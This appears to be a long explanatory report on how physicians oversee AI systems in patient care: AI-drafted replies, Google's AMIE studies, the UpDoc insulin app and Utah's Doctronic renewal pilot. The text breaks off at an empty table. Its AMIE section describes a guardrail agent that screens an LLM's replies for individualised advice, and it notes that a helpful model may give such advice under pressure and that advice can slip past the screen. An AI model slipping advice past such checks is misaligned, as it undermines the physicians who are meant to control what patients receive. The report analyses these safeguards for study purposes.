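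The law does not exempt a reply that a clinician approves with a click and never reads. In practice, though, a glance earns the same exemption as a careful check and takes less time. Physicians who break the law answer to the state medical boards, while facilities and clinics face the enforcement rules attached to their licences. But a regulator who saw only the sent message would struggle to tell how carefully anyone had read it.

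Hospitals could supply better evidence. The New York researchers used audit logs to study how clinicians handled drafts, and Stanford's records held both the draft and the final reply. Similar logs might show whether a reviewer opened the medication list before approving the new thyroid dose. Opening the list would not prove that the reviewer thought carefully, but a reviewer who never saw it could not have checked the dose against it. A test inbox like Biro and colleagues' would reveal more than counting edits would, because a doctor can correct the greeting and still overlook the dose.

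### What patients prefer to be told

Restoring the April wording would probably reduce patient satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They read replies to a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote others, which physicians checked. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as human-written or AI-written, sometimes falsely, or left it unlabelled.

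Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, and by 0.43 points for how cared for they felt. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label, regardless of who had written the reply. With the AI label, 78% were still satisfied, compared with 82% with the human label and 81% with no label. The label's effect did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the topic.

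Satisfaction was about the same whether a message was labeled as human-written or had no label, which may mean people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, many patients who receive a reviewed AI draft without a disclaimer will mistakenly believe a human wrote it. The participants were volunteers, mostly well educated, and none was waiting for news about their own scan, so real patients might react more strongly.

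In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI's role. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That would be fair if Dr. T. had decided what to say and used the software to phrase it, but misleading if Dr. T. had approved the draft unchanged after 20 seconds. "AI drafted this message and Dr. T. reviewed it" is less flattering but more accurate, and it might prompt the woman with the thyroid result to ask whether Dr. T. had noticed her racing heart.

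## Google's AMIE: a physician's approval before advice

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system built on the company's Gemini LLMs, interviews the patient before a physician reviews its conclusions. The physician therefore depends on the AI for much of the patient's history as well as for the advice, whereas a clinician editing an AI-drafted reply starts from a question the patient wrote.

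Google has tested two ways of keeping a physician in charge. In a simulation published in 2025, AMIE could tell patients what might be wrong with them only after a physician had approved the message. In a Boston clinic, AMIE told patients what might be wrong while a physician watched the conversation live. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both studies.

### From interview to approved message

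The version that waits for approval is called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". As Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe it, several agents (LLM programs with separate jobs) handle a text consultation between them:

1. A dialogue agent asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the case, which guides its next question.
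2. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that could help to tell them apart.
3. It gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. Throughout the conversation, a guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contains individualised medical advice. It gets at most three attempts per reply, to avoid keeping the patient waiting.
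5. A note-writing agent then produces a SOAP note, a standard medical format with sections for the patient's account (subjective), findings and measurements (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message that gives the patient the diagnosis and plan.
6. A physician reviews the case and decides what the patient will receive.

Google designed the review screen, which it calls the clinician cockpit, with ten outpatient physicians. The cockpit shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask the patient to have a follow-up consultation.

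Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician does not have to be present during the interview. It is a form of prior review, and the transcript allows the physician to catch errors that are not apparent from the note alone. In one case, g-AMIE omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen from its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note was internally consistent, so a physician would have had to read the transcript to find the mistake.

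### What counts as individualised advice

The guardrail checks for specific diagnoses based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and for recommendations tailored to the patient, whether for a drug, a test, a referral or a lifestyle change. General information is allowed, so g-AMIE could say that headaches have many causes but not that this patient's headaches are migraines.

The guardrail agent is an LLM. Its instructions contain the definition and many examples, and Google refined the instructions using earlier AMIE conversations in which medical students had labelled the advice. The dialogue agent also has instructions to avoid giving advice, but Vedadi and colleagues did not consider that enough, because worried patients press for answers and an LLM trained to be helpful may give them.

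It is sometimes easy to tell whether a reply broke the rules. When a patient-actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't "provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time". A human physician working under the same rules clearly broke them by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood work was on its way and that it was important to adjust her dose.

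Other cases are harder to classify. g-AMIE told a patient who had given a blood-pressure reading that it would be "helpful to get a more detailed log", which requests information but also recommends monitoring at home. A nurse practitioner explained a pathology report to a patient who had miscarried, and added that someone should be monitoring her hormone level. The evaluator did not rate either reply as definitely containing advice. Explaining the report seems acceptable, because the patient already had the diagnosis, but the remark about monitoring is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

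People also disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations, they agreed on only 80%. In the main study, a single evaluator judged each conversation.

A guardrail that works reply by reply also has many chances to fail. If advice slipped through in 1% of replies, a conversation with 13 replies would have about a 12% chance of at least one breach.

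The definition creates a problem in emergencies, because "Go to the emergency department now" is a recommendation tailored to the patient. A service that used this guardrail with real patients would need an exception for urgent warnings or a physician available to take over immediately.

### Sixty scenarios with patient-actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with patient-actors. The FDA's discussion paper describes this kind of testing as one form of confirmation. Half the scenarios involved conditions that, under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage independently, and the other half involved conditions outside that range.

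The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who in the United States diagnose and treat patients under varying degrees of physician oversight. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individualised advice, then write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing whether an AI or a person had done the interview. Other physicians then rated the whole process.

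| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations rated free of individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
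| Final result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

g-AMIE's possible breaches occurred in six conversations, against five for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so the two groups kept to the rule about equally well. g-AMIE asked about more of the ten warning symptoms listed for each scenario, although Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician would not be expected to cover them all. The plans were the weakest part of everyone's work. Even g-AMIE's contained well under half of the expected steps, according to the LLM that scored them.

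False or misremembered details appeared at broadly similar rates, 12.5% for g-AMIE and 14% to 21% for the human groups. The actors rated g-AMIE higher on qualities such as empathy and listening, perhaps partly because it wrote longer replies.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these results as a contest between AI and clinicians. The human groups had not been trained to consult by text or to withhold advice. Physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think, and many learned in medical school to take a history by testing possible diagnoses as they go. Having to keep those diagnoses to themselves may have disrupted their questioning. An LLM can follow an unfamiliar instruction without practice. The study therefore supports the claim that g-AMIE can work within these limits more strongly than the claim that it takes better histories than physicians do in ordinary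 appointments.

### What the overseeing physicians changed

The overseers sent g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in half of g-AMIE's notes and to edit the message in 36.7%. Some edits corrected false details, added tests or directed the patient to more urgent care. Others only shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

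These edits did not make the diagnoses more accurate overall. Independent evaluators found that the edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The edits also tended to worsen its choice of tests, though they improved its follow-up arrangements. The evaluators considered the final decision appropriate in half of the cases. In 43.3% they disagreed with how the overseer had edited the message, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send a message.

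This resembles the argument by Emanuel and colleagues that human review can make a stronger system worse. But g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. The overseers also had no training in this kind of review, and they and the evaluators may have had different ideas about what a note is for. Most importantly, adding a warning about when to seek urgent help does little to raise a score for diagnostic quality. One of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. Correcting one such omission may do more good than several unnecessary edits do harm, but 60 scenarios are too few to measure whether it does.

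The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The real saving is uncertain because the two times come from separate experiments. In interviews, overseers said reviewing and editing took considerable effort. They also wanted more ways to contact the patient, which would help when g-AMIE had not asked an important question.

### Real patients under live supervision

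*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with patients who had urgent-care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From April to November 2025, the researchers invited these patients to chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. AMIE took a history and then, instead of withholding possible diagnoses, listed them for the patient with disclaimers. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. The researchers stored AMIE's full management plan separately, and neither patients nor clinicians saw it.

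One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each conversation through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor stayed out of sight and had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
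- a request from the patient to stop

As soon as the chat ended, the supervising physician spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors. The physician could leave a minor error, such as a wrong date, until then, and intervene during the chat if the advice was dangerous.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment. The supervisors did not stop any conversation for safety reasons. According to the March 2026 preprint, they made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

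Reports on the version published in *The Lancet* in October give a higher count of chats that physicians corrected or added to. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts it at up to six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes one invented statement and five conversations in which clinicians added information. It also reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. The stop criteria did not catch this disclosure, which is the kind g-AMIE's guardrail is designed to prevent.

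None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging but does not rule out serious problems. If 3 in every 100 conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a study of this size. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had decided beforehand that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health. None of the participants went on to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises a real emergency.

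This screening missed two patients, who had to leave the study during the chat because one had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. The reasons for the visits in their records did not match what they wanted to discuss. A clinic that used AMIE without a supervisor would need another way to catch such cases.

### How good were the diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each appointment, physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record and made a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. It was in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. A list of up to seven possibilities can help a clinician prepare, but a patient reading it has no good way to tell which one to worry about.

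These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first. AMIE could therefore have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers scored it against. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases, but that could be chance, or the conditions may have been easier to recognise. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed.

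Evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and hidden plans with those of the clinicians, without being told which was which. They found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. The evaluators could sometimes recognise the source. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

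Clinicians who had read the transcripts completed 44 surveys. They described the transcript as helpful for preparing in 75% of these surveys, and said in 57% that it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment. In another 16 surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to read it.

### What patients thought of it

Patients' attitudes towards AI, measured by a standard questionnaire, improved after the chat and stayed at that level after the appointment. Most would be happy to use AMIE again. In interviews, participants praised its plain language and said it helped them organise their thoughts.

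Trust was weaker. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or found it honest and trustworthy. Real patients rated trust lower than actors had in earlier studies, perhaps because actors have no private medical information at stake.

The improvement in attitudes may not be due to AMIE alone. Patients filled in the second questionnaire after talking to the supervising physician, who had just addressed their concerns and corrected any mistakes. They knew throughout that a physician was watching, and they had volunteered for a study of AI. People who distrust chatbots, or who would be upset to receive a list of diagnoses from one, were probably less likely to take part.

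### What a single group of patients cannot show

Every participant in the Boston study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. The study can show that such conversations are possible in a working clinic and how often supervisors stepped in, but not whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, more productive appointments or faster recovery. When clinicians said that AMIE had changed what they did, the change could have been for better or worse.

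The study design also cannot separate AMIE's effect on safety from the effect of supervision. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without such close oversight. The researchers agree that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

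The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), makes a more hopeful claim. The claim has some basis, because clinicians said in interviews that they could build rapport faster with patients who arrived prepared. But only ten clinicians gave interviews, and nobody measured the same relationships without AMIE.

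A randomised trial could address some of these questions. Google is running one across the United States with Included Health, a health care provider, to assess AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. In August 2026, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing.

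### Clinician time and scale

| | Approval before advice (g-AMIE) | Live supervision (Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient does not see during the chat | Any individual diagnosis or recommendation | AMIE's full management plan |
| When the physician can act | Before the advice goes out | During the chat or just after it |
| An error that can still reach the patient | Advice that the guardrail misses, or a mistake that the physician approves | Anything that AMIE writes before the supervisor reacts |
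| Physician time | Reading and editing each case | The whole chat and the conversation afterwards |

Withholding advice protects patients from frightening or mistaken suggestions but delays correct advice. A worried patient who asks g-AMIE about cancer has to wait for an answer until a physician reviews the case. In Boston, patients received possible diagnoses immediately and could ask about them, which risked causing needless anxiety.

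The arrangements differ most in how much clinician time they take. Suppose a physician needs 20 minutes for a full text consultation. If reviewing g-AMIE's work takes 40% less time, the physician needs 12 minutes and can handle five patients an hour instead of three. If an AMIE chat also lasts 20 minutes, a live supervisor can watch at most three an hour, with no time left to set up the call or talk to the patient afterwards. The patient still needs an appointment with another clinician. Live supervision of this kind adds to the clinic's work. AMIE might recover some of that time by shortening appointments, but the study did not establish that it does.

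Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screens, and supervisors had to help some of them with logins and permissions. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement is resource-intensive. It is a sensible way to protect the first hundred patients, but few clinics could afford it as a routine service.

As a compromise, a physician can check replies shortly after the AI sends them. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. One physician can then cover several chats, but a patient could act on a bad answer before the physician reviews it, and physicians must still be on duty whenever the chatbot is running.

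Asynchronous approval scales better because physicians can do it whenever they have time, and an hour of their work covers more patients. A physician must still review every case, so a clinic with ten times as many patients would need about ten times as many hours of review. Shorter notes could reduce that time safely if they left out only repetition. Physicians could also save time by reading less carefully, which is a real risk because doctors readily accept drafts that look adequate.

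## UpDoc: insulin instructions by chatbot under a physician's plan

A physician can approve a rule once and let software apply it each day, instead of approving every message. UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, tells patients how much insulin to inject, following a plan that their own clinician has set. No clinician has to see each instruction before the patient does.

Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, blood sugar low enough to cause shaking, confusion or, at worst, unconsciousness. The right dose varies from person to person, so clinicians start with a low dose and adjust it in steps, a process called titration. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports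 that clinicians typically adjust the dose only at clinic visits three to six months apart, and that most patients on insulin do not get a dose that controls their diabetes.

### Who decides what

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes three components:

- **A web portal for the clinician**, who chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the response to symptoms and to high or low readings.
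- **A phone app for the patient**, who reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
- **A cloud application** with two parts. The Conversation Service, or "UpDoc Agent", talks with the patient. The Clinical Service presumably calculates the dose, since the FDA places that calculation in the cloud application.

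The clinician therefore sets the plan, fixed software calculates the dose and, according to the company, an LLM conducts the conversation. The FDA calls the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. One of the company's patents, in Justia's *Patents Assigned to UpDoc Inc*, describes a similar separation, in which a voice system turns the patient's answers into formatted data for a separate application engine. The LLM might word its questions differently each morning, but it should have no influence on the dose.

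### An invented plan, day by day

The following patient and plan are an illustration. The general limits come from the company's summary of the device, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. These limits allow dose increases every 3 to 10 days and reductions every day, and by default they cap each change at 20%. The target and step size follow *From guidelines to practice*, an Egyptian expert opinion on diabetes care.

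A doctor prescribes 20 units of insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin, each evening. The patient measures blood sugar before breakfast, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the doctor enters these rules:

- The target is 80 to 130.
- Every three days, average the last three readings. Add 4 units if the average is above 180, or 2 units if it is between 131 and 180, provided that the patient took every dose and had no low readings or symptoms.
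- After any reading below 70, tell the patient to eat something sweet and test again, and take 2 units off that evening's dose.
- After a second reduction within a week, alert the doctor and allow no increases until the doctor has reviewed the plan.
- Never exceed 40 units.

| Day | Reading | What the system does | Evening dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | Records it | 20 |
| 2 | 186 | Records it | 20 |
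| 3 | 189 | Adds 4 units, because the average is 189 | 24 |
| 4 | 158 | Records it | 24 |
| 5 | 149 | Records it | 24 |
| 6 | 152 | Adds 2 units, because the average is 153 | 26 |
| 7 | 66 | Advises something sweet and a second test, and takes off 2 units | 24 |
| 8 | 118 | Records it | 24 |
| 9 | 68 | Gives the same advice, takes off 2 units, alerts the doctor and blocks increases | 22 |
| 10 | 124 | Locks, because the patient mentions a tight chest, which the plan does not cover | No new instruction |

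The lock on day 10 is a feature of the real product. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not list, UpDoc stops adjusting the insulin and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A listed symptom can lead to either a changed dose or a lock.

Repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician, but the published documents do not make clear whether a lock also alerts the clinic or only advises the patient, who may ignore the advice. They also do not make clear whether a patient should keep taking the last dose during a lock, which matters because going without long-acting insulin for several days can do harm too.

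### The comparison with an older calculator

UpDoc reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which required the company to compare it with a device already on sale. The company chose d-Nav, an insulin app from Hygieia that the FDA cleared in February 2019. Both products require a prescription. In both, a clinician sets up the treatment and software calculates the next dose from the patient's readings.

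Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, which reproduces Hygieia's submission, shows that d-Nav was sending patients new insulin doses "without concurrence from the prescriber" years before LLM chatbots became common. Hygieia had in turn compared d-Nav with My Insulin Doser, a calculator that could run on a Palm Pilot. The FDA regulates UpDoc, d-Nav and My Insulin Doser under a rule written for lung-function calculators.

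The comparison is sound for the dosing arithmetic but provides little evidence about the conversation, because d-Nav's patients entered their data on a keypad or through a linked meter. UpDoc also lets clinicians raise doses every three days with some insulins, while d-Nav raised them at most once a week.

UpDoc's maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, but did no clinical testing. The FDA concluded from the usability studies that patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely, but it does not report how many people took part or how many mistakes they made. Hygieia's submission for d-Nav also contained no clinical trial, so the FDA was consistent.

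The decision summary does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the public record does not identify a model, its version, its instructions or how it was validated. Information about the LLM comes mainly from UpDoc, which announced the clearance in June 2026. That day, Innolitics could not rule out that the announcement referred to a newer, unpublished clearance, but two law firm publications, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, connect it to the December decision.

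The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make changes such as adding languages, raising the maximum dose that clinicians can set, or redefining what counts as a symptom of hypoglycaemia, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic. The plan does not cover replacing the LLM. A new model could change how the app interprets what patients say, but the company would have to assess whether it required another submission.

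### The Stanford trial

A randomised trial has tested the idea behind UpDoc, but with different software. From 2021 to 2022, Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker with patients from four Stanford primary care clinics. Nayak and Vakili later founded UpDoc. Vakili, now its chief executive, confirmed the connection in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, describing a research system the founders had worked on when "it wasn't UpDoc at that time".

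The trial assigned 16 adults to the assistant and 16 to usual care for eight weeks. Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target and titration instructions. Patients in the assistant group then talked with it for about two minutes each day and received an updated dose. The assistant followed fixed rules and did not use an LLM.

| Result | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
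| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with blood sugar under control at eight weeks | 81% | 25% |
| Average dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Recorded insulin doses taken | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

These benefits are large, probably because patients with the assistant received between four and five times as many dose changes. A nurse who phoned every few days might have achieved much the same, but few clinics can spare one. The assistant does not seem to have reduced appointments. Both groups averaged 1.3 visits during the trial, although Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Alexa, manage my diabetes* says that the assistant's users needed far fewer appointments to get their diabetes under control.

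The trial was too small to establish safety. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients using the assistant, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks. Blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit, and patients reported most of the data themselves. The trial is good evidence for frequent titration under a plan approved in advance, but it cannot show how reliably an LLM collects the facts that titration depends on.

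### Approving a rule instead of each dose

With UpDoc, the clinician reviews each patient's dosing rule once, before it is used, and afterwards reviews the alerts, instead of checking every dose in advance. Checking one daily insulin dose for each of 100 patients, at a minute per dose, would take an hour and forty minutes every day, and the clinician would probably be skimming by the fortieth patient.

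The arrangement also avoids some automation bias, because a clinician who writes a plan forms a judgement before the software proposes anything. Since the rule is fixed, testers can run thousands of invented sequences of readings through it and know exactly what it will do with each.

The clinician can still approve a bad plan, and then the mistake repeats. Defaults make this more likely, because a busy doctor may accept them without reading them. If the dose rose by the default limit of 20% every three days, it would double in 12 days. In the invented plan, the doctor's maximum of 40 units would prevent a much larger overdose, so it deserves more thought than the percentage limit.

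Errors can also arise even when the plan is good, because the calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. According to Innolitics, the main remaining risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts from the conversation or sends them to the wrong place.

Suppose the patient's last three readings are 128, 115 and 132. They average 125, so the dose should stay the same. If the app records the spoken "115" as 150, the average becomes 137 and the dose rises by 2 units. Recording 67 as 167 would be worse, because the patient would get no advice to eat something sweet and might get a higher dose. A linked meter avoids the problem, and reading each number back to the patient would reduce it. If the way data enter the system changes in the future, the FDA requires imported values to match manually entered ones exactly, but it gives no error rate for spoken readings.

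Symptoms are harder to record than numbers. The company states that UpDoc only logs whether symptoms are present and does not interpret them. But a patient might say, "I was a bit sweaty around three, but it passed." Logging that as either a symptom or no symptom requires interpretation, and if the app logs no symptom, the lock never operates. The lock is also so strict that it could discourage patients from reporting symptoms. A patient who mentions a sore knee and loses that day's instruction may answer "no symptoms" next time.

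Patients can also give the system wrong information by mistake. Someone who forgets two injections but reports taking them will have high readings, and the software will raise the dose even though the current one was never tested. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that inconsistent late-night eating is also a challenge for simple rules based on morning readings.

Finally, the plan can go out of date. Suppose a second diabetes drug, started by another clinic on day 6, caused the low readings on days 7 and 9. *GLP1-RA and SGLT2-i*, a review of newer diabetes drugs, warns that adding a drug to high-dose insulin can increase the risk of hypoglycaemia, and cites studies that suggest cutting the insulin in advance for some patients. The invented plan reduced the dose only after each low reading, but a doctor who knew about the new drug might have prevented those readings.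 In the Stanford trial, clinicians revised the plans of 4 of the 16 patients within eight weeks, so an annual review would be much too infrequent. Plans could expire after a few weeks unless the clinician renews them, and a new prescription in the patient's record could suspend dose increases until someone has checked the plan.

Some hospitals using UpDoc may currently have more oversight than its design requires. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians are still "double-checking the system" because real-world use involves unknowns that studies do not. If those physicians compared the recorded readings and symptoms with the original conversations, they could measure the errors missing from the FDA's summary.

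### "First" and "agentic"

UpDoc (2026) describes its product as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs, and as the first cleared "agentic clinical AI platform designed to support doctors". The claim about LLMs may well be true, but it does not appear in the FDA's clearance documents. Other insulin apps have also been described as firsts. Hygieia (2019) called d-Nav the first phone app to titrate doses for all types of insulin regimen and deliver them directly to patients. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a rival product, cleared in September, as the first app to deliver autonomous dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin.

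"Agentic" usually describes AI that pursues a goal through several steps and chooses some of them itself. The company's announcement mentions adjusting medications, facilitating laboratory orders and coordinating with care teams. The FDA cleared a narrower product, a prescription device that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions from a clinician's plan. The clearance documents do not describe it ordering laboratory tests or choosing a treatment. A hospital buying the wider platform should ask which functions the FDA has examined.

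ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, apparently thinks the agentic milestone has not yet been reached. In September 2026 it announced a programme to create the world's first FDA-authorised clinical agentic AI, for heart failure, and chose UpDoc as one of the developers. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the work will include clinical trials and comparisons with cardiologists, which the insulin product did not need for its clearance.

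The heart-failure system would also separate conversation from clinical authority, but ARPA-H describes a rules system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols. In the insulin app, the rule calculates the dose, so the LLM has nothing to choose. A rule that only checks proposals could let the AI choose any action the protocol permits, including one that is wrong for the patient. Steptoe expects companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each later product.

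## Utah's prescription renewals: physician review withdrawn in stages

UpDoc follows a plan written by the patient's own clinician. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that decides whether a patient should continue a drug that another clinician prescribed. At first, a physician must approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, physicians will check renewals only after the AI issues them, and later will check only a sample.

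State licensing law normally reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed professionals. In 2024, the Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend specific rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must do this with the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing. The office, the division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, which said that Doctronic would become the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

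### What the AI may renew, and how it decides

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs.

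A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the label and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and any blood tests that the drug calls for.
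4. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a note that it came from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The AI must also escalate complex cases, conflicting information and signs of a complication from the drug.

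This interview may be more thorough than many human renewals, but it depends heavily on what the patient knows. Suppose a woman takes lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor on the list, and last week's blood test showed a potassium of 5.8. Her doctor's office left her a message about it that she hasn't heard yet. She truthfully tells the AI that she feels well and has had her blood test. Surescripts shows which drugs she has received, but not her test results. Unless the AI asks for her potassium result and she can find it, she will probably get another 90 days of tablets at the same dose.

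### Three phases

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The first 250 | The next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| What physicians review | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Every decision, afterwards | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases |
| What they can still stop | The wrong renewal itself | The rest of the course | Repetition of a fault, once they find a case of it |

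Some published accounts give different numbers from the signed agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviews before phase two because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. The agreement requires 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to check every one.

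The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set the level that Doctronic must reach. State officials have said only that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. If they choose the level after seeing the results, they will find it hard to show that they would ever have held the company back.

Retrospective review works better for renewals than for many other decisions. A patient who has taken the same tablet for two years will rarely be harmed by one more day of it, so a physician who cancels a mistaken renewal the next morning usually prevents most of the damage. The exceptions are patients whose situation has just changed, such as someone on a blood thinner who has started to bleed. The agreement sets no deadline for the review, though one would matter a great deal for these patients.

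### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to results published in May and reported by Fierce Healthcare. The table scales these results to 1,000 requests, far more than the pilot had handled, on the assumption that the physicians' verdicts on escalations apply to every escalated case.

| AI's decision | Requests | What the physicians thought |
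|---|---|---|
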